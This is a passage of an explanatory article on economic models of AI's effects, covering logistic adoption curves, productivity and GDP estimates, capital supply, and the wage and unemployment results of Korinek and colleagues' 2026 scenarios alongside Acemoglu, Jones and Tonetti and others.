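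In Korinek and Suh's model, a shift in income from wages to profits does not slow investment, because a single representative household receives all income and decides how much to save. This assumption would make little difference in an economy where most workers save little anyway, but it would matter more if pension funds supplied much of the money for data centres.

### The S-shaped curves of the 2026 model

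Many models separate what AI can do from how quickly firms adopt it. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), AI capability grows exponentially, but the share of tasks it can automate has a ceiling, set by work that needs physical skill, social judgement or, by law, a person. Adoption follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape for the spread of a new technology. It rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again near its maximum.

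Korinek and colleagues use logistic curves for both the affected share (m) and the diffusion share (d). For the affected share, the curve is

m = M / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t*)))

where M is the ceiling, κ is the slope and t* is the date at which m reaches half of the ceiling. The ceiling is 0.624, which represents all cognitive work. For diffusion it is 1, since people could in principle use AI for every instance.

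The slope follows from the starting value, the 2030 value and the ceiling. In the substantial scenario, m rises from 0.14 in mid-2026 to 0.30 at the start of 2030. At first, the work that AI can affect is 0.14/0.484, or 0.29 times the cognitive work still beyond its reach. By 2030 the ratio is 0.30/0.324, or 0.93, which is 3.2 times as high. On a logistic curve this ratio grows at a constant rate, so

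κ = ln(3.2)/3.5 = 0.33 a year

The same calculation gives 0.14 for the modest scenario and 0.75 for the extreme one. The slopes for diffusion are 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74. Multiplying the two curves gives the AI-performed share at any date, including dates before the scenarios begin:

| AI-performed share, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
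| Mid-2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 17 |
| Start of 2030 | 4 | 12 | 30 |

All the scenarios have the same automated share in mid-2026, so those with steeper growth must have had lower shares before then. The extreme scenario implies that AI did almost no work at the start of 2025. Better records of past use could therefore help show which slope is closest to the truth, without waiting for 2030.

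On the Census Bureau's older survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 to 10 percent in about 20 months. That is a logistic slope of about 0.50 a year, almost the same as for diffusion in the substantial scenario. The comparison is rough because firms that already use AI may extend it to more of their work faster or more slowly than other firms adopt it.

Korinek and colleagues calculate the slopes backwards from the 2030 values they chose, so the slopes are not estimates of how fast technology spreads. The ceiling has little influence on the path. Raising it from 0.624 to 1 in the substantial scenario would change m at the start of 2028 only from 20.1 to 19.8 percent, because the curve still has to pass through the same two points. Someone who disagrees with the path should therefore dispute the 2030 value.

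The ceiling becomes important later. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual path never joins their AGI paths because its tasks have a different distribution. By contrast, Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios have the same ceilings, so their curves all lead to AI taking part in all cognitive work. If the modest curves continued after 2030, the AI-performed share would reach 12 percent in 2034, only about four years later than in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues don't extend their scenarios that far, and extending these curves means assuming that a modest outcome in 2030 only delays reaching the same ceilings.

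## From the automated share to output and growth

Once a scenario has a path for the share of work that AI performs, a single multiplication gives a rough path for productivity. Converting that into a path for GDP requires further assumptions, mainly about how much new capital investors supply and how much the work still done by people limits total output.

### The productivity rule

If contract review accounts for 1 percent of all spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, the economy can produce everything it did before for 0.1 percent less. The rise in TFP is the sum of such savings over all tasks. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten. In the 2026 model's terms, the rule is

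rise in TFP ≈ labour share × m × d × a

Multiplying the AI-performed share, m × d, by the labour share converts it into a fraction of all spending. Multiplying that by a, the saving on each instance, gives the total saving as a fraction of spending. In the substantial case, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The automation share (ψ) doesn't appear in the rule. If AI cuts the cost of a review from $100 to $64, productivity rises by the same amount whether or not a lawyer still takes part.

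The rule is accurate only for small changes. Spending on complementary tasks falls as they get cheaper, so each further fall in cost saves less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exact formula in Korinek and colleagues' model is

rise in TFP = −2 × ln[1 − labour share × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]

which gives 0.029 for the substantial case instead of 0.032. If tasks were easy to substitute, the error would go the other way:

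| Rise in TFP by 2030, log points × 100 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Exact, elasticity of 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| Exact, elasticity of 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 19.9 |

The rule also assumes an efficient economy, in which workers freed from one task soon move to other useful work. This assumption fits the extreme case poorly, because the model's formulas imply that GDP in that case would end more than 10 percentage points higher if displaced workers could switch occupations at once.

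### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the same multiplication. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) used ratings of what AI can do, with occupations weighted by pay, to estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of US work. He assumed that firms could profitably use it for 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. Two experiments suggested an average saving of 27 percent on labour costs. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, he reduced this to 14.4 percent of total costs. The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over a decade. Many summaries still quote 0.71 percent, from an earlier version of the paper.

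These inputs are almost the same as in the modest case of the 2026 model:

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect, percent | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of that work done with AI, percent | 23 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All human work done with AI, percent | 4.6 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Saving on each instance, percent | 27 | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Rise in TFP, percent | 0.66 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |

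By the start of 2030, the modest case reaches roughly what Acemoglu expected by 2034. The larger results come mostly from AI doing more work. In the extreme case, AI takes part in 6.5 times as much work as in his estimate, while the saving per instance is only twice as large.

The 23 percent is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often an image-recognition system would cost less than the workers it replaced. A law firm that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot faces very different costs. Acemoglu tested other changes, such as cheaper chips or the larger savings found in an experiment with programmers, but these raised the total to only about 0.9 percent.

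He thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. On hard tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right answer depends on context and nobody can quickly check the result. He assumes that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. The average saving then falls by a fifth, which lowers the rise in TFP to 0.53 percent.

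AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) presents the opposing view that difficulty is a continuum that AI keeps climbing, and notes that AI has passed medical and bar exams. Exams are weak evidence for this because they have answer keys, which Acemoglu's hard tasks lack. But Acemoglu acknowledges that his figure of a quarter is a guess, and he leaves out any effect of AI on science.

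### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

Because TFP leaves out the contribution of extra capital, GDP rises by more than TFP whenever AI leads people to invest more. Acemoglu estimates that a TFP gain of 0.66 percent would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP. If investment responds as it did to earlier automation, the GDP gain could reach about 1.5 percent.

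In the substantial case of the 2026 model, higher TFP adds about 3 points to GDP by 2030. The capital stock ends 13.8 percent above the no-AI path, which adds about 5.4 points because capital receives a little over 40 percent of income. Higher unemployment subtracts half a point. The total is about 8 log points, or 8.3 percent.

AI attracts capital in two ways. It raises productivity, which increases the return on almost any investment, as any useful invention does. It also moves work from people to machines, which requires investment in more machines. Through this second effect, the automation share affects GDP even though it has no effect on TFP. If AI only ever assisted people in the substantial case, TFP would rise by the same 3 percent, but under the model's formulas, GDP would rise by less than 5 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

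People don't get all of that extra GDP to spend. Acemoglu points out that the part due to extra investment adds nothing to welfare, because people consume less while they pay for it. Capital also wears out. The 2026 model assumes a capital stock worth 3.5 years' GDP and replaces 5 percent of it each year. In the extreme case, replacing the additional capital as it wears out would use up almost 10 of the 32 points of extra GDP. If foreigners financed the data centres, part of the remainder would go abroad.

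GDP can rise while people become worse off, because it counts whatever they pay for, including addictive apps and defences against AI-assisted hacking. In an example that Acemoglu calls very speculative, such activities raise GDP by 2 percent and lower welfare by 0.72 percent.

### The 2026 model's results

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
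| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| TFP growth over the past year, percent | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |

Almost all of these gains come from AI doing existing work more cheaply. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to productivity in every case.

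The growth rates are for a single year in which the AI-performed share rises quickly. In the extreme case, growth of 15.4 percent in 2029 depends on that share rising from 17 to 30 percent of human work during the year. If the share and the gain per task both stopped rising, growth would fall back towards 2 percent, though GDP would stay higher.

Such growth also could not last indefinitely. If AI took part in every instance of cognitive work, with the gain per task and the automation share still at their extreme values for 2030, GDP in the model would be about 2.4 times the no-AI path, even after every displaced worker had found a new job. At the 2029 pace, the economy would reach that level in a little over four years. To keep growing that fast, it would need AI that saves ever more on each task, or robots that take over physical work.

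These results depend on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage rise in the capital stock for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and reran the model with other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Extreme: GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
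| Extreme: capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Extreme: net return to capital, percent a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing hardware, which companies can build in a year or two with money from all over the world.

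The investment required makes a lower value look more realistic for the extreme case. With GDP of $33.56 trillion on the no-AI path in 2030 and a capital stock 3.5 times as large, 56.3 percent more capital is worth about $66 trillion. That is roughly half of everything the US would produce between mid-2026 and 2030 in the extreme case, and it would be needed in addition to ordinary investment, which already takes a quarter of GDP. Cheaper hardware would reduce the amount. But the model doesn't include people's decisions about how much to save, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone would fund the investment. Even the 21 percent gain, in the first column, requires about $39 trillion. The substantial case needs $16 trillion, which is a lot but much easier to imagine.

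### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the scarce tasks that limit total output "weak links." Charles Jones also helped develop the 2026 model.

Suppose a builder spends equal amounts on ten tasks, all done by people. Machines then make six of the tasks free and unlimited, while the crews for the other four stay the same size. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output rises by only 48 percent. Their formula is

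new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went on the tasks that are now free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The result is very sensitive to both:

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 percent | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 60 percent | 1.48 | 2.5 | 16 |
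| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Even if it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, and find that making all of it free would raise GDP by less than 20 percent.

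The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so displaced workers stay idle. If the builder moved everyone into the four remaining crews, each crew would be 2.5 times as large and output would rise to 3.7 times its old level. Likewise, if all cognitive workers moved to the remaining human work and did it equally well, GDP would rise by nearly half. Many would do it less well, at least at first, so the true figure probably lies between this one and the formula's.

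Jones and Tonetti give two main reasons for such a low elasticity. First, most studies find that capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, and in Jones and Tonetti's model tasks must be even harder to substitute. Second, the share of income in US private business that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though chips became vastly more powerful. If tasks were easy to substitute, spending would have shifted towards the work that computers had made cheap.

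Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023. On this account, improving machines at tasks they already do soon adds little, and growth depends on automating more tasks. The figure is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about how many tasks each industry had automated. If the true pace was half of what those answers implied, the evidence that machines improve faster than people almost disappears.

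### When no essential task needs a person

In the formula, output has no limit once s reaches 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti accept this, with growth exploding if machines can eventually do everything. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, however, making the other 95 percent free raises output 3.6 times, after which growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

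The dispute is therefore mostly about when the last essential tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for these tasks include calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

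In Jones and Tonetti's simulations that also let automation speed up research, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past trends. If machines can do every task and the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040. Its author expects at least 30 percent by then, because they think automation will come sooner.

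*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) questions how the model treats bottlenecks. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but inventors have most reason to work on the most expensive remaining task. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to relieve the shortage of people. Both changes would speed up growth, but he hasn't modeled them, so the size of the effect is unknown. Research directed at a bottleneck can also fail. High wages for nurses have been a reason to automate nursing for decades, yet people still do most of the work.

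In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the supply of computers and robots is the bottleneck even in an economy that needs no human work.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Part of the wide spread in published growth estimates comes from comparing different things. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and 18 percent is an annual rate, so the annual gap is about 250-fold. Cunningham's collection lists the 18 percent as extra growth, although that figure includes the 2 percent the economy would have had anyway.

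The lower estimates differ mainly in how much work they assume AI is used for. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that their work accounts for 60 percent of the economy. That gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent, over ten years, about 27 times Acemoglu's result. Their saving per task is almost the same as his, but they apply it to 60 percent of the economy, while his 4.6 percent of human work amounts to about 2.5 percent of the economy.

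Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence for each input and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times his figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept his 23 percent figure for profitable use but assumed that savings would grow from 25 to 40 percent, and got 0.15 points. The bank Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and got 1.5 points.

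The highest estimates assume that machines take over every task, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also leads to full automation, with growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. It assumes that the world invests whatever would be best for a typical household, which would have meant investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Ege Erdil, its lead author, doesn't expect such growth in the US within ten years.

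| Estimate | Extra growth, points a year | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | AI does 4.6 percent of human work |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Few profitable uses, but growing savings |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (TFP) | Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (output per worker) | AI takes over up to a quarter of work |
| Baily and co-authors | 2.8 | AI helps with all cognitive work and speeds up innovation |
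| Korinek and Suh | 16, after AGI | Machines can do every task |
| GATE | About 27, by 2035 | Full automation and enormous investment |

Many of the estimates in the lower and middle ranges share inputs, so the number of estimates in a range is weak evidence that the range is right. Economists at the IMF and the European Central Bank adapted Acemoglu's framework for Europe. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth, based partly on Goldman Sachs' estimate, and worked out the effects on output and inflation.

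AI Frontiers traces the spread to disagreement over whether AI can do hard tasks, whether institutions slow its adoption, and whether it can automate research. In the 2026 model's terms, the first question is mostly about the affected share and the second about the diffusion share. AI Frontiers omits two other sources of disagreement, the elasticity of substitution and the supply of capital.

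## From the automated share to wages and jobs

Suppose AI performs 12 percent of human work in two economies and cuts the cost of each task by the same amount. Under the formulas of Korinek and colleagues, average pay could still end up 4 percent above the no-AI path in one economy and 1 percent below it in the other. Pay depends partly on how much of the work AI does without people, how many new tasks appear for them, and how readily investors supply capital. Unemployment then depends on how fast wages adjust and how hard it is to change occupation.

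### Who gets the savings

If a lawyer earns $100 for reviewing a contract and AI cuts the cost to $64, the economy saves $36. When the lawyer still does the review with AI's help, the $64 is the lawyer's pay. When software does it alone, the $64 goes to the owners of the software and computers, and workers lose the full $100.

Those workers then look for other work, and what they can earn depends on the price of capital. In the 2026 model, approximately,

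change in average wage = m × d × a − (2/3) × change in the rental price of capital

The first term is the productivity gain from AI. The rental price is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year, and two thirds is capital's 40 percent share of income divided by labour's 60 percent. Automation makes firms want more machines. If investors supplied them all at an unchanged price, workers would receive the whole productivity gain, however many tasks they had lost. Average pay in the substantial case would then be 5.5 percent above the no-AI path. But the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, which leaves workers with a gain of about 2 percent.

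The table below starts from the substantial case and changes only the automation share of AI use (ψ) and the reinstatement ratio (ρ). The figures come from the model's formulas, assuming that everyone is employed and AI has no effect on research.

| ψ | ρ | Average wage, percent from the no-AI path | Labour share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI only assists) | – | +4.1 | 59.7 |
| 0.75 | 1 | +4.9 | 61.1 |
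| 0.75 | 0.5 | +2.9 | 57.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 (substantial case) | +1.7 | 56.1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | +0.5 | 54.4 |
| 1 (AI works alone) | 0 | −1.0 | 52.5 |

In the last row, pay falls even though GDP rises by about 13 percent. In the row with one new task for each task automated, the labour share rises above its starting 60 percent. This is because work done by AI has become cheap and tasks are complements, so a larger part of spending goes to the work people still do.

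Usage records give at least a rough idea of ψ, but the evidence for ρ comes from before AI. Korinek and colleagues rely on a 2019 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. The modest case keeps the later period's ratio of 0.5. The extreme case sets the ratio to zero, far below its level in either period, although the ratio had already halved before AI could write a contract or a computer program.

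Salesforce laid off 4,000 customer support workers but reported that 20,000 of its employees now hold AI-related positions that did not exist a year earlier, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Nahradí AI lidské zaměstnance?*. Some of those positions may be old work with a new title, so companies' own counts don't settle how AI affects the number of jobs.

### So-so automation

The supply of capital can change the average wage more than any of this:

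| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage, percent from the no-AI path | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Extreme: average wage, percent from the no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |

Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3, half the figure implied by a study of how much wealth households build up over decades. Anyone who doubts that investors can fund the extreme case's machines by 2030 therefore also has reason to doubt that average pay would rise in that case.

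Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when machines take over a lot of work but do it for only slightly less than workers cost. A supermarket's self-checkout till might be an example, if it replaces a cashier and costs nearly as much. In the model, the pay for that work moves to capital regardless of the saving, but workers can gain much only if the saving is large.

Suppose AI in the substantial case saved about 10 percent on each task instead of 36 percent. By the model's formulas, TFP would rise by only 0.7 percent. GDP would still rise by about 6 percent because firms would install many more machines, but the average wage would fall by about 2 percent. Firms would still automate because software would cost slightly less than a worker.

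Compensating the losers is hard in such an economy. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI displaces workers as in the extreme case and capital is scarce. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would then take 84 percent of the GDP gain. In the extreme case itself, it would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. No country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

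### What happens to a displaced office worker

For example, once AI can do much of an insurance company's bookkeeping, the company wants fewer accounts clerks at their current pay. It would keep them all if pay fell far enough, but in the model pay falls only half that far in a year, so the company cuts jobs.

Firms first reduce cognitive employment by not replacing people who quit. In normal times, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month. In the substantial case, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, so firms could make the whole reduction without laying anyone off. In the extreme case, it falls by 21.5 percent, mostly in the last two years, which is too fast for firms to achieve through quits alone.

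If the clerk loses her job in the extreme case, she looks for another office job and for work outside the cognitive occupations, such as construction or home care. Her search for outside work is only 4 percent as effective as that of someone who already comes from a non-cognitive occupation. Korinek and colleagues call this the search discount.

In the model, an unemployed cognitive worker normally has about a 21 percent chance of finding a job in any month, mostly because of openings for other cognitive jobs. But when cognitive firms are laying people off, they post no openings, so she can only find work outside cognitive jobs. With a discount of 0.04, her chance of doing so can't exceed about 3 percent a month, however many openings there are. At that rate, she would search for almost three years on average.

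Meanwhile, other occupations are growing. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits would lead to more projects and so more demand for builders. Each month, employers in the growing occupations advertise enough jobs to fill half of their shortage in the extreme case, a quarter in the substantial case and a tenth in the modest one. The clerk earns the same as everyone else in her new occupation as soon as she is hired. Real workers who lose their jobs, however, typically take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent in their next job, and those who change occupation lose the most.

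In the substantial case, 622 of every 1,000 workers start in cognitive occupations. By 2030, 25 of them have lost their jobs in these occupations, including 18 who have moved to non-cognitive occupations and 7 who still need to.

### How often people change occupation

The normal search discount, 0.17, comes from US survey data for 2010 to 2019. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19 percent found it outside the cognitive occupations, while 11 percent of job-finders from other occupations moved into cognitive ones. The odds of crossing are 19/81, or 0.23, in the first direction and 11/89, or 0.12, in the second. Multiplying the two odds cancels out any difference in the amount of hiring between the two groups of occupations, and the square root of the product is 0.17.

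Sales and office workers took jobs outside the cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. The figures for managers and professionals imply a discount of about 0.09, and the substantial case uses 0.08. The extreme case uses 0.04, based on a guess that moving to such jobs gets harder when a large part of an occupation is searching at once.

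A Goldman Sachs study found that people who lost AI-exposed jobs from 2025 on searched about a month longer for work than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. For their survey of the public, Korinek and colleagues convert search times into discounts by treating three months as normal. On that scale, a four-month search gives a discount of about 0.13, closer to the modest case than to the substantial one.

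The match is approximate because Goldman Sachs' figure includes people who stayed in their old occupation. The bank also had to guess whom AI had displaced, since its data don't record why a job ended. It based this guess on the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI, and whether the employer had eliminated the position.

### The results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
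|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, percent from the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Cognitive wage | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Total capital income | 0 | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
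| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

The average wage in the extreme case makes workers look better off than they are because it counts only people who have jobs. Workers as a group, including the unemployed, earn just 0.5 percent more than they would without AI. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, and other workers gain almost exactly the amount that cognitive workers lose. Capital owners receive practically all of the extra GDP.

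The substantial case is much milder, but its labour share still falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as the US labour share fell in the four decades after 1980. Its unemployment rate of 4.6 percent would be ordinary by US historical standards, while the extreme case's 11.9 percent would exceed the peak of just under 10 percent that followed the global financial crisis.

Changes in these labour shares are more comparable with official data than their levels are. The model starts at 60 percent, but Axios reports that workers' share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

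### Pay cuts or unemployment

How the extreme case hurts cognitive workers depends on how quickly their pay falls. Korinek and colleagues measure this by how much of the gap between actual pay and the pay at which firms would employ everyone remains after a year. They use 50 percent in all three scenarios. Other values give very different results in the extreme case:

| Pay gap remaining after a year | 0 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
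|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, percent from the no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Wage in all other occupations | +70.1 | +33.6 | +25.8 | +21.1 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 36.6 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 29.2 |

With fully flexible wages, almost everyone keeps a job, but pay for cognitive work falls by 42 percent. Pay has to fall that far because tasks are complements, so firms buy little extra cognitive work when it gets cheaper. With very rigid wages, cognitive pay rises slightly, but nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed.

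The 42 percent is probably too high. With flexible wages, other occupations end up paying almost three times as much as cognitive ones, and many office workers would surely quit to retrain. But in the model, people change occupation only after a spell of unemployment, and a better wage elsewhere doesn't make them more likely to quit.

The evidence on wage rigidity is mixed. Employers usually reset pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests that about 90 percent of the gap would remain after a year. But new hires' pay follows productivity almost one for one. Korinek and colleagues argue that a large, visible and permanent shock would break down resistance to pay cuts, as partly happened in 2009 and 2020.

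So far, AI seems to have had little effect on base pay. Using ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that firms in AI-exposed occupations were adjusting employment instead. If that continues, the right-hand columns of the table are the better guide, and the main scenarios understate unemployment. But AI's effect has been small so far, and employers may respond differently to a large shock.

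### Where the model could go wrong

The model has only two groups of workers, and it puts call centre agents and surgeons in the same one, the cognitive group. That group includes all healthcare practitioners, so registered nurses' pay falls by 11.5 percent in the extreme case, like everyone else's in the group. Anthropic's interactive companion suggests nursing as a job that displaced programmers could move into, but in the model a programmer who became a nurse would still be in the cognitive group.

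An average cognitive wage also hides differences within an occupation. Korinek and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Pay rises when AI does the simple part of a job, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and falls when AI does the expert part.

The large pay rises outside cognitive work depend on the absence of capable robots. Builders and carers earn 33.6 percent more in the extreme case because machines can't do their work and other workers are slow to move into these jobs. Better robots would hurt both these workers and displaced office workers, who would have fewer jobs to move into. If machines could eventually do nearly everything, wages could collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

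The model also can't produce a slump in demand. Food service belongs to its growing group of occupations, so in the extreme case restaurants hire more people even though cognitive workers' total pay has fallen by almost a third. If restaurants cut jobs instead, unemployment would rise above 11.9 percent, and the clerk would have even fewer jobs to apply for.

Some economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the country needs more lawyers. The model can't produce this result with an elasticity of 0.5. Any elasticity above 1 would be enough if AI only assisted people. But in the modest case, where AI does half of its work alone, the elasticity would have to be above about 2.3, and in the substantial case above 3.6. The objection is much more convincing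 if AI mostly assists, or if it creates many new tasks.

Historical data give this some support. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy, found that employment grew faster from 2005 to 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI. This was true of jobs that involve analysing information, but in jobs that involve influencing or assisting people, more exposure was associated with slower growth in employment and pay.

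A Pew Research Center analysis compared employment in 2017–2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekadan etkilenen mesleklerde istihdam artışı erkeklerde, kadınlara göre daha yüksek* reports that men's employment grew about 24 percent more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while women's employment growth differed little by exposure. Pew does not claim that AI caused the growth. Many exposed occupations might have grown faster without AI, but exposure alone is a poor reason to expect an occupation to shrink.

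### What the labour market showed in 2026

None of the scenarios implies much job loss yet. If AI performed 1.4 percent of human work in mid-2026, the model's formulas put cognitive employment 0.3 to 0.8 percent below the no-AI path, depending on the scenario. That gap is too small to see clearly in national statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy, and an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

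Young workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This pattern is consistent with the importance of ψ in the model.

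A gap of 19 percent is far larger than the model would produce at this stage, and AI may not explain all of it. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's records. A general hiring slowdown would also reduce employment most in this age group. If an occupation hires nobody for a year, its 25-year-olds age out of the group and no 22-year-olds join, so the group shrinks by about a quarter even if employers aren't avoiding young workers in particular.

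Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment data and didn't find it. Recent graduates' unemployment rate in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Both findings can be right, since a graduate who works in a restaurant because no software company is hiring adds to the payroll gap but not to unemployment.

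Most of the evidence suggests that firms are hiring less rather than laying people off, much as they would in the model's substantial case. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people are taking longer to find jobs, not because more people are losing them. Economists at the Dallas Fed also found few signs of layoffs, but they attribute lower youth employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, rather than to longer searches by the unemployed.

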